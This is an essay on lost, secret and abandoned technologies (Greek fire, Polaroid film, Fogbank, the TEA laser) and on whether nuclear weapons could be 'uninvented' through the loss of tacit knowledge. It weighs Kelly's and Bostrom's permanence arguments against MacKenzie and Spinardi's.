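# Lost, secret and abandoned technologies as evidence on whether discoveries can be reversed

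## What it would mean to reverse a discovery

People often say that discoveries are irreversible because the world cannot go back to not knowing how to do something once someone has found out. The claim comes up most often in arguments about weapons. If the knowledge behind the atomic bomb is permanent, governments could destroy every warhead under a treaty and still be able to build more, so some people conclude that nuclear disarmament is impossible. How strong this argument is depends on what kind of knowledge is meant.

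Nuclear weapons depend on some knowledge that is hard to lose and some that is easier to lose. The physics of fission is in textbooks all over the world. Mackenzie and Spinardi, two researchers who reject the usual view that the bomb is permanent, still expect textbook physics to survive anything short of a social catastrophe, as they write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article. But the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American stockpile, struggled when it needed to produce Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads, after the plant that made it had closed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed thin records and the departure of almost all the staff who knew the process.

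According to a question-and-answer sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA denies that it lost the knowledge, though retirements had complicated "the task of recreating a new capability from scratch". These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an agency can keep its files on a process and still be unable to run it. Knowledge of fission would survive any number of retirements because it is in textbooks, but a process that only a dozen retired workers know how to run may be lost when they die.

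### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down in words, numbers or drawings and others can copy without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. People learn it mainly through practice and personal contact. Both definitions follow *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995).

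The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his best-known formula, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to explain how. She can ride even if her theory of balance is wrong, but she would no longer be able to if she fixed her whole attention on the separate movements.

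Polanyi argues that instruction works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. This is his reply to the objection that people who teach one another to ride and swim must be able to tell what they know. Likewise, he says, a medical textbook gives the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Written instructions can therefore be complete and still not be enough to do the job. Polanyi also holds that all knowledge ultimately rests on a tacit process, but only the narrower point matters for lost technologies.

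"Have not written down, and perhaps cannot" covers both knowledge that could be written down once someone identifies it and knowledge that can't be. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but saw many of them break apart. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the sweat and skin they left behind were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Once the engineers had worked this out, they could write the remedy down as an instruction to wear fabric gloves, whereas nobody can write a similar instruction for the cyclist's balance.

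Which knowledge is tacit also changes over time. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory typically depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so users now need little beyond training on the machine. Losing a few experts would have been a serious problem for a laboratory early on but would hardly have mattered later.

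### Capability and knowledge of possibility

Capability means the power to make or do the thing now, which takes more than knowledge. Dennis's list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A capability also has to be maintained. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that a nuclear-armed state must keep funding programmes, training recruits, writing manuals and refurbishing weapons, and that the capability starts to break down if that effort slackens.

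Another kind of knowledge is knowledge of possibility, which means knowing that a thing can be done without knowing how. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought this was the most valuable piece of information. He wrote in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer", though the figure is not a measurement. He argued that the only atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built, and that it gave this secret away to everyone.

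Any of these can disappear while the others remain. *Technically Lost*, by Matthijs Maas (writing online as criticalmaas), collects many such partial losses. NASA still has the design papers for the F-1 engine, which powered the Saturn V moon rocket, but the skill to build it is missing. Workers built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody recorded, and even the designers did not fully understand some aspects of how it ran.

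Polaroid stopped making its instant film in 2008. A group of enthusiasts calling themselves the Impossible Project bought the production machinery and, according to Cut Out + Keep's *Impossible Project*, assembled a team of ten former employees. Michigan Public (2010) reported that, even with the machines and experienced people, the group had to use a different process because the original chemicals were no longer available.

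Historians know that Greek fire, the incendiary weapon of the Byzantine Empire, was possible because it existed, but they still argue about what was in it. Even the knowledge that a technology existed can be lost. The Middle East had a technically sophisticated block-printing industry between the 9th and 14th centuries, and people forgot it so thoroughly that scholars only recently rediscovered it. In other cases the objects survive but the knowledge of their use does not. Archaeologists have Roman dodecahedra, small hollow metal objects with twelve faces, and do not know what they were for.

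### Forgotten, secret or abandoned

A technology can go out of use because people forget it, keep it secret, or decide to stop using it.

A skill can be lost when the last person who practises it dies. The Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019) lists the making of paper moulds and deckles, the frames used in papermaking by hand, as extinct in Britain because its last practitioner, Ron MacDonald, died in 2017. A secret skill survives, but outsiders are kept from learning it. Wiener's example is Renaissance Venice, where the state ordered the private assassination of craftsmen who emigrated, to keep its monopoly of certain arts. People can also abandon a technology without forgetting it or hiding it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, and Carrigan notes that its nuclear energy and enrichment programmes continued.

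The distinction matters because each route leaves something different behind. A craftsman who dies may leave tools and finished pieces but nobody who can explain them. People who hold a secret can still sell it, leak it or be spied on. A government that gives up a weapon may keep the engineers, the plant and the files, which would make its decision fairly easy to reverse.

In practice, technologies that are kept secret or abandoned are often then lost. McDonald's guarded the recipe for its "special sauce" so closely that, after changing the formula in 1991, it lost track of the original and in 2004 had to reconstruct it with help from a supplier. Greek fire was probably also forgotten because it had been kept secret, which is how Maas explains its loss. Polaroid abandoned its film for commercial reasons, and soon the film's exact chemistry could not be reproduced.

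### A scale of loss

"Lost technology" can mean anything from a legend to a product that a factory could soon start making again. Maas distinguishes ten degrees of loss. The six below simplify his scale.

| Degree of loss | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never existed | The accounts rest on legend, misreading or fraud | Archimedes' solar heat ray |
| Obsolete but reproducible | Demand has gone, but people who wanted to could make it | Athenian triremes, which modern builders have reconstructed |
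| Understood but no longer makeable without rebuilding skill | The theory survives; the experienced people, tools or parts do not | The F-1 engine, before its re-engineering in 2013 |
| Lost and later recovered | People regained it after a real gap | Fogbank; Mesoamerican rubber |
| Lost but equalled by other means | The original method is still unknown, but other methods do the same job | Greek fire |
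| Lost and unequalled | Nobody knows how to make it and nothing matches it | The Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed and played music |

Two of Maas's degrees are missing because one covers technologies still in production with fragile supply chains, and the other covers technologies whose raw materials have run out. He also allows for technologies that nobody remembers. No one can list those, so any count of lost technologies must be too low by an unknown amount. The forgotten printing industry was one of these until scholars found traces of it.

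Sorting cases into these degrees takes judgement, and Maas is inconsistent about Damascus steel. He first gives it as an example of a technology that is lost but equalled. Later he lists it among the recovered ones, while adding that nobody can reliably reproduce it, partly because the original ores ran out. The sorting also depends heavily on how narrowly one describes the technology. For example, instant film is available again, but not Polaroid's original film.

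### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to each story of a lost technology. Did the technology exist as described? Could people who wanted it no longer get it? What did it take to recover it?

Asking whether a lost technology ever existed rules out more than the obvious legends. Stradivarius violins are real, but Maas doubts that they ever had the unique quality that people credit to the maker's lost secrets. If Maas is right, no such secret was lost.

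From here on, "reversal" means that a discovery stops being usable, for a stated time, by people who would want to use it. This definition separates loss from disuse. Hardly anyone today could buy an automatic device for tipping a bowler hat, but hardly anyone wants one. A technology that sits idle for thirty years has been reversed for that time only if somebody who wanted it could not have had it, and often nobody knows whether they could have until somebody tries.

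The difficulty of regaining a lost capability can be measured by the time, money and people it takes, compared where possible with the first invention. The Impossible Project, which revived Polaroid instant film, began work in October 2008 with ten former employees, and Michigan Public was describing its film by March 2010, about a year and a half later. PetaPixel's *Inside the Only Polaroid Factory in the World* (2026) found the plant still running, with a few of the old Polaroid staff. Because the group had saved the original machinery just before it was due to be destroyed and had experienced staff, the revival is good evidence of what a team can do with those advantages but poor evidence of what it could do without them.

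These questions show why a claim that something is "irreversible" needs to specify a period and a population. The Heritage Crafts Association's first Red List, in 2017, classed the making of sieves and riddles as extinct. By the 2019 edition two new makers had taken it up, and NSEAD, a British association for art teachers, reported that both were starting commercial production. The list also covers only the United Kingdom, so a craft it classes as extinct may be flourishing elsewhere. Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*, a press release for another edition, uses the more precise label "extirpated (locally extinct)".

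A discovery can be reversed in a population as small as one institution. By 1799 the Royal Navy had made lemon juice its standard cure for scurvy. In 1860 it switched to a substitute that did not work, and the real remedy was not rediscovered until the early 1900s. For about forty years sailors were without the cure, even though they still wanted to avoid scurvy.

The claim that discoveries cannot be reversed is either false or untestable unless it specifies a period and a population. If it means that no group ever loses a technique it still wants, the Navy's case refutes it. If it means only that someone will eventually regain the technique, no case could refute it, because any technique still missing might yet be recovered.

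Specialists in disarmament face the same difficulty when they ask whether giving up a weapon is irreversible. Ritchie describes a spectrum of irreversibility based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At the low end, a state has taken its warheads apart but kept the components and everything else. Towards the high end, it has also given up the means of production. He borrows a distinction between "adequate" and "total" irreversibility and regards total irreversibility as unattainable, because a state willing to spend any amount of time and money could probably rearm. He also distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intention to do so.

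Views on the wider question fall into three groups. Some hold that discoveries are permanent, because knowledge that has spread widely enough will always survive somewhere and people can always use it again. Others, including MacKenzie and Spinardi, hold that skills die with the people who have them, so a technology can undergo "uninvention", after which later builders must partly reinvent it. A third group holds that societies can leave a known technology unused. In the words of an essay at Common Dreams, an American news and opinion site, bad ideas "don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned".

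## The view that discoveries are permanent

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made the most sweeping version of the claim. He said on American public radio in 2011 that no "species of technology" had ever gone extinct worldwide, meaning that somebody somewhere still makes new examples of every tool or invention in history. Robert Krulwich, a science journalist, replied that he would need half an hour to find an exception. NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011) recounts that he checked carbon paper, engine parts for steam-powered cars and Paleolithic hammers, and found that people were still making all of them.

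Kelly had held this view since at least 2006, when he published *Immortal Technologies* on The Technium, according to CogDogBlog's *Not One Tech Extinction* (2011). In that post, he tested the view by searching online for the items on a page of farm tools from the 1898 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, an American mail-order firm. He chose farm tools because he expected hand-powered corn shellers to be harder to find than pots and hammers. He found a newly made version of every item on the page for sale. About 5,000 Americans still chip stone arrowheads and spear points by hand as a hobby, and an archaeologist who studied them estimated that they make over a million a year.

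Krulwich then asked his audience for extinct technologies and put the three best candidates to Kelly: the Roman corvus, a spiked boarding bridge that sailors dropped onto enemy ships; ferrite memory cores, which stored data in early computers; and radium suppositories. In The Technium's *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Kelly says he answered by citing gangplanks, ferrite cores for uses outside computing, and modern devices for treating the rectum with radiation, and Krulwich conceded.

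He may have conceded too soon. A gangplank does not spear an enemy's deck as the corvus did, and Kelly admits that whether the two belong to the same species may be "a game of semantics". A commenter in MetaFilter's *No Tool is Gone, Under the Sun* (2011) proposed Kodachrome as a counterexample, a colour film that was no longer made, and neither were its processing machines and dyes. Kelly could reply that other colour films exist, but if a technology survives whenever a close relative does, hardly any technology could be called extinct.

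Kelly's test also covers only the present. A technology that vanished for decades and then came back would pass it, as the Royal Navy's cure for scurvy does. So Kelly could be right about every item in the catalogue even if discoveries had been reversed for long periods. He says that people can resurrect a forgotten technology, and he names two possible exceptions to his rule, Greek fire and the quipu, the knotted strings on which the Inca kept accounts. The Long Now Foundation's *Why Technology Extinction Is Rare* reports that he later came across Indecks, a card system for organising information that was extinct as far as he could tell. His considered view is that extinction is very rare, which is easier to defend than what he said on the radio.

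Étienne Fortier-Dubois came to a similar conclusion by going through the usual examples of lost technology. According to Maas's summary, he found that few technologies flourished and then disappeared without anyone recovering or equalling them, that many famous candidates were never lost, and that the real losses were marginal. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Fortier-Dubois describes his "historical tech tree", a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them.

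He says techniques are rarely lost because people document the important ones and later engineers can work backwards from surviving objects. When a technique does disappear for good, he thinks it is usually because nobody wants it enough to recover it. For example, engineers can already make durable concrete and fine steel, so they have little need for the exact Roman or Damascus methods. He limits the claim to large, connected civilisations and accepts that small, isolated groups have lost useful techniques.

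Fortier-Dubois also leaves exceptional skill out of his definition of technology. The German glass artists Leopold and Rudolf Blaschka made such lifelike models of flowers that people credit them with secret methods. He thinks they were simply very good, and that someone who cared enough could become as good. Much of his disagreement with MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from this definition, because they count the disappearance of a skill as the loss of a technology.

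### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom worries about black balls because he believes people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

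Bostrom supports this view with a thought experiment in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A government might close its physics departments to protect the secret, but some of the excluded physicists would work it out, officials would leak it, and scientists abroad would discover it. He adds that even if civilisation collapsed and people forgot the method, they would find it again once they returned to nuclear physics.

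Bostrom's thought experiment favours his conclusion because the imagined method of making a nuclear bomb needs no skill and uses materials found everywhere. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that simple recipes are hard to suppress, but weak evidence about demanding techniques. Bostrom accepts that technological regress could make a weapon infeasible again, although he doubts that anyone could cause it in one chosen field. He also points out that finished weapons could outlast the ability to build them.

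Bostrom made a more general argument, the technological completion conjecture, in an earlier paper, *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide. He reasoned that general progress makes neglected problems easier, until even a tiny effort can solve them. He restated the conjecture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*.

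Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people to reach, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued. The first is unlikely to apply to lost technologies, since somebody has already made them work, but the second could, because people may never try again.

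If the conjecture is true, any important capability that people lose will return as long as research continues, but there is no limit on how long this might take. The Indus Valley civilisation built large-scale urban sanitation and then abandoned it, and according to Maas, nobody developed it again until the Romans, 2,500 years later. That history is consistent with the conjecture. The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than methods, so napalm would make up for the loss of Greek fire even if nobody ever learned the Byzantine recipe.

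The saying that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons applies the same idea to a single case. Critics tend to attack the inference that the weapons must be permanent because the knowledge is. A speaker at the Carnegie Council calls the saying "a specious argument", on the grounds that what matters is whether the weapons are useful. An essay at History News Network accepts that nobody can disinvent anything, but compares the argument to claiming that a man will live for ever because he cannot be "disborn". Neither reply disputes that the knowledge is permanent.

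### Four reasons why knowledge might last

The simplest reason to think discoveries are permanent is that many people hold copies of the knowledge, so it survives when one workshop closes or one library burns. Kelly finds ox-carts in Burma and hand spinning in Bolivia long after richer places gave them up, and he describes culture as the memory of technology.

Objects can also preserve knowledge after their makers have died, because later builders can measure them, take them apart and try to copy them. They are better evidence of how they were made than of how people used them. Modern builders can reconstruct Roman artillery, but Maas says that most of the procedures for operating it are lost. Kelly says that samples of the quipu survive without the knowledge of how the Inca used them.

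Knowing that a technology is possible helps people recover it even when no copy or object survives. The nuclear arms race gives some support to Wiener's view that this knowledge is worth half the solution. Before the first atomic bomb exploded, a group of scientists including James Franck and Leo Szilard warned in a secret report that, without international control, an arms race would follow "the first revelation of our possession of a nuclear weapon". Times Higher Education's *We must do more to prevent nuclear war* quotes the report and says they were right. Maas notes that the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 is generally thought to have spurred on the Soviet project by showing that such a bomb could work. The memory that a lost technology once existed can likewise spur on someone trying to recover it.

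Inventors sometimes recreate a technology without the original work. According to Asterisk, the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. The reinvention did not depend on Losev's work surviving, but it took 35 years.

Finally, recovery needs somebody to pay for it. Hobbyists buy new parts for steam cars, and tourists buy stone axes in New Guinea. Demand for weapons comes from fear. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that states acquire nuclear weapons in response to a perceived need. If so, a disarmed state under serious threat would have reason to spend heavily on rearming.

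Demand is also the easiest of the four reasons to misuse. If someone dismisses every unrecovered technology as unwanted, no loss can count against permanence. The argument is fair only if there is separate evidence of what people wanted. The Royal Navy, for example, wanted to prevent scurvy throughout the decades when it had no cure.

### How much copies help

A simple model shows how far the number of copies matters. Suppose that *n* holders, such as workshops or libraries, each have a technique, and that each has a probability *p* of losing it within a century, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a probability *c* of a catastrophe that destroys the knowledge of all of them at once. The technique disappears if the catastrophe happens, or if it does not happen and every holder loses the technique separately:

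chance of total loss = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The table uses invented values. Each holder has a 50 per cent chance of losing the technique within the century (*p* = 0.5), and the shared catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening (*c* = 0.02).

| Holders (*n*) | Chance that all would lose it separately (*p*ⁿ) | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
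| 10 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

Going from one holder to three cuts the risk of loss from 51 per cent to 14 per cent. But with six or more holders, the shared catastrophe accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and the knowledge would be hardly safer with a thousand holders than with ten. At that stage the only way to make it much safer is to reduce *c*, for example by keeping copies where a single war or decision cannot destroy them all.

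Counting the holders of a discovery can make it seem more secure than it is, because the holders may not be independent. The Royal Navy had many ships, but a single change of supply lost it the cure for scurvy on all of them. Manufacturers of ritonavir, an HIV drug, became unable to produce its original crystal form after a different form contaminated all the production facilities. Maas, who describes the case, adds that they compensated with a refrigerated capsule.

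For the world as a whole, *c* has been low so far. Bostrom observes that every societal collapse in history has been local, so other advanced societies could continue from where the failed one left off. He also warns that growing interdependence might expose all of civilisation to the same collapse, in which case more copies would give less protection than they used to.

The model covers only one century. Over longer periods, teaching new holders protects a technique much more than having many holders at one time. If the ten holders in the table never passed the technique on, and each had the same chance of losing it every century, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that all of them had lost it after a thousand years. If the survivors taught enough people to bring the number back to ten at the start of each century, the chance would be about 19 per cent.

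### Losses that left no trace

The main objection to the permanence view is that any list of lost technologies used as evidence for it is incomplete and favours the ones that are easiest to recover. A technology gets on to the list because it left some sign of itself, such as an object or a description. The same signs help people to recover it, because they show that it was possible and often give clues to how it worked.

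To see how much this could matter, suppose that people lost 100 technologies over a long period, that 40 of those technologies left traces, and that recovery was much more common among those 40 than among the other 60.

| | Lost | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left traces | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Left no trace | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 38 | 38% |

A historian who could study only the 40 losses that left a trace would conclude that people recover four in five lost technologies, when the true figure is fewer than two in five. The six recoveries in the second row would not correct the mistake, because anyone who reinvented a forgotten technique would be credited with a new invention. The size of the error depends on the unknown number of losses that left no trace.

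Kelly's evidence has the same weakness. A national mail-order catalogue lists goods that many people owned and that came with a printed description, so they were unusually unlikely to vanish. When Krulwich asked the public for extinct technologies, people could name only those they had heard of. Fortier-Dubois built his tech tree mainly from Wikipedia and treats a Wikipedia page as a sign that a technology belongs in the tree. This method is sensible for charting known inventions, but it cannot reveal forgotten ones.

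The Long Now Foundation essay agrees that finished technologies rarely go extinct, but argues that the steps leading to them often do. Modern hobbyists can make excellent arrowheads, but nobody practises the many poor methods that early toolmakers must have tried and rejected. Someone adapting a design to new materials may want to know why those methods failed.

Defenders of permanence can reply that important technologies tend to leave traces. A technique that thousands of people used for centuries probably left tools, waste and written references, while one that a single inventor tried and dropped may have left nothing. If so, the untraced losses are mostly minor. Suppose that 30 of the 100 technologies in the example were important, that 20 of those left traces, and that the recovery rates stay the same. People would then have recovered 17 of the 30, or 57 per cent. That is much higher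 than the 38 per cent for all 100, but still well below the 80 per cent that the historian would report.

The reply is strongest for the last few centuries, when printers spread descriptions of important techniques in large numbers. It is weaker for the ancient world, because Maas estimates that perhaps 98 or 99 per cent of ancient Greek and Roman literature has disappeared, and some technical writing probably went with it. It is also weaker for techniques that leave little behind, such as navigation methods that sailors memorised as poetry. Scholars only recently rediscovered a medieval printing industry, which suggests that even a sophisticated technology used for centuries can leave traces too faint for most people to notice.

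Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. Textbooks everywhere explain their physics, so the problem of missing evidence hardly affects the claim that this knowledge is permanent. But building the weapons also takes skills that textbooks leave out, and these are a more serious challenge to the claim.

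## The view that skills die with the people who hold them

In a 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physics of the bomb will survive but argue that people could still uninvent nuclear weapons. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of his essays.

On this view, nobody can design a nuclear weapon from documents alone, because the work also needs judgement that designers have never managed to write down. New designers acquire this judgement by working for years beside experienced ones. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with the judgement would die before they could pass it on. Later builders would still have the textbooks, the drawings and perhaps some old warheads, but they could not simply copy these and would have to work out the missing skills for themselves, as the first builders did.

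MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a gap of two generations might be enough for the skills to be lost. A designer who finished training at thirty-five, just as the work stopped, would be sixty-five after thirty years and could still teach, although skills decay without practice. After sixty years the same designer would be ninety-five, and probably nobody with the skills would be left to teach them.

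MacKenzie and Spinardi use stone tools to show what reinvention means. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age toolmakers, which had long been extinct in industrial societies. But they had no instructions to follow, so it is hard to tell whether they chip flint as their ancestors did or have developed a new skill with similar results. Kelly cites modern arrowheads as evidence that old technologies never die, while MacKenzie and Spinardi see the craft as one that people had to learn again from the beginning.

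### What the documents leave out

The first builders of the atomic bomb, at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, greatly underestimated the practical work. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the new recruits five lectures that already contained the idea of the bomb and much of the physics. A year earlier Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, had written that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan, from late 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

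Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Much of the rest came from tasks the physicists had expected to be simple. The staff had to learn to cast uranium and plutonium, to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and to make detonators fire at almost the same instant.

This history proves that nuclear physics was not enough to make a bomb, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. Metallurgists and engineers might have supplied it from their own textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests that the knowledge was tacit, but they call this conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on had not been asking whether it was.

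Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly held between 1989 and 1991, are more direct evidence. By then designers had put a great deal of their knowledge into computer programs, which they call codes, each between 100,000 and a million lines long. If written knowledge could replace judgement in any field, it should have done so in weapons design.

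The designers said that it had not. One estimated that the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Even when a code gave the right answer, the designers sometimes did not know why. They had particular trouble with boosting, in which a weapon injects fusion gas into its core as the core begins to explode. The fusion starts only once the explosion is under way, so nobody can study it properly in a laboratory, and in a full test the bomb destroys any instrument close enough to record the details.

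A designer therefore had to know which parts of a code to trust, and to judge how age, temperature or a small change in manufacture would affect a weapon. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge kept changing.

The interviewees said that a newcomer with a background in the right areas of physics took five years to become useful and about ten to train fully. One counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War. The figures differ partly because there is no agreed test of a good designer, but all are small for a country with thousands of warheads.

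Senior designers reviewed their juniors' calculations, and colleagues argued at length over every design before it went into production. The judgement therefore belonged partly to the group, so a single survivor could not have passed on all of it.

Production workers had skills of their own. In one cruise missile warhead, workers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another layer to it. They could tell by eye when the metal turned shiny and then slightly hazy, and none of the several instruments the laboratory tried did this as well. Someone also had to decide which parts with small scratches could be used, since throwing them all away would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California judged 150 to 200 reports of such defects each month for each weapon system.

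### Reasons to doubt the designers

Many of the designers had a motive for stressing judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the claim that only testing could train a designer supported their position. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, publicly dissented. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who arrived at the laboratory in 1987, looks back on the dispute in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

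MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have liked to say that their programs were sufficient. This is a fair answer to the charge of self-interest, but the testimony has another weakness. Most of the interviewees had designed very light, compact warheads, in which a small error could make the weapon fail. A larger and simpler bomb tolerates more error, so its builders might need much less judgement.

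The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958, and this pause offers some evidence that does not depend on designers' general opinions of their craft. Some senior staff left the American laboratories during the pause, and interviewees recalled that those who remained, especially the young, came to trust their calculations too readily. When testing resumed, the laboratories checked how weapons were affected by the decay of their tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in boosting. The test showed that designers had severely underestimated the effect, which cast doubt on many weapons already in the stockpile.

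The pause was far too short to destroy the skill, but the designers lost some of their ability to tell good calculations from bad ones, and they did not notice until they had a real explosion to compare them with. Designers at a laboratory that never tests again might lose the same ability without finding out. In 1993, when Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future, one of them predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

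The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. A designer who was thirty-five then is now close to seventy, so the conditions that worried the people at that meeting now largely exist, even though the country has not disarmed.

### The laser study

Some of the best evidence that written instructions can fail comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure and has no connection to nuclear secrecy. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how scientists learned to build it. He wanted to know how to identify the groups within which scientists really share knowledge, and he followed the laser from Quebec, where its inventors built the first one, through laboratories in the United States to laboratories in Britain.

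No group that he followed built a working laser from published papers and other written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had first been in personal contact with people who had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough. The laboratories were reputable, so general incompetence does not explain the failures.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of the laser's large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it suddenly. Scientists who had only the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the laser's top electrode too long. Those who had visited a working laboratory would build an awkward metal frame to hold it close to the electrode.

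A longer wire has a higher inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more strongly. For a voltage *V* across a wire of inductance *L*, the current rises at *V*/*L*, so doubling the inductance halves the rate. The laser needs a very fast discharge and will not work if the current rises too slowly. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams only show which parts are connected and don't show how far apart they are.

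Collins says he had never heard of tacit knowledge until a referee pointed out that his paper described it, and he then put the term in the title. This makes it less likely that he found tacit knowledge because he was looking for it. But he studied only a few groups in the early years of one device, and somebody could later have written better instructions that mentioned the length of the wire.

The study is also about how a skill spreads, so applying it to how a skill is lost takes some care. If every group with a working laser disappeared, later scientists would have only the papers, and Collins's results suggest that they would fail at first. They might still succeed eventually, as the inventors in Quebec did by experiment, with no working laser to visit. So people who lack contact with a skilled group can still get the technology, but they have to repeat some of the inventing, which is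 what MacKenzie and Spinardi predict for nuclear weapons.

A later case involved the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, which measures how slowly the material loses energy when it vibrates. Russian scientists had measured it, but Western scientists trying to repeat the measurements took about twenty years to succeed, in the summer of 1999, according to Collins (2001) in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

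### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to think that the usual idea of tacit knowledge covers too many different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides it into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that anybody needs to hear it. The position of the capacitor is an example, since one sentence would have conveyed it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by taking part. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, depends on knowing what other road users expect, which varies by place and over time.

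The three kinds differ in how easily they can be saved or recovered. An interviewer who knew what to ask could save much relational knowledge before its holders died. If nobody asked, later builders might still find the answer by experiment, as the laser builders could have done by moving the capacitor. Somatic knowledge dies with each person, but later learners have the same kind of body and can regain it through practice if they know what to aim for. Collective knowledge is the hardest to save, because it disappears when a community breaks up, even if all its members are alive.

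The designers' skills seem to include all three kinds. A designer could have written down some of what he knew about scratched parts. The worker who watched for haze on the metal had trained his eye. The habit of arguing over one another's calculations until the group trusted a design was collective, and no archive could preserve it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews do not show how much of the designers' judgement was of each kind, so it is unclear how much a determined effort to record it could have saved. The abandoned textbook suggests that one author could not record a good deal of it, but a single failed attempt is weak evidence that nobody could.

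### How much harder the second attempt would be

MacKenzie and Spinardi say that people could still re-create nuclear weapons after their "uninvention", so they don't use the term to mean a permanent loss. They give three reasons why re-creating the weapons might be easier than the first attempt.

Later builders would know that the bomb was possible and which methods had worked, so they could put their resources into one material and one design. The Manhattan Project had to pursue both uranium and plutonium, and two ways of setting off the explosion, because nobody could be sure which would succeed.

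Some of the skills would also survive in other work. Nuclear power engineers handle fissile materials and calculate how neutrons behave in them, and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape an explosive blast. Dennis points out that the first bomb builders also drew on skills from outside weapons work. Many American physicists of the 1930s were amateur radio enthusiasts who had learned to solder, find faults in vacuum tubes and read circuit diagrams by building their own sets.

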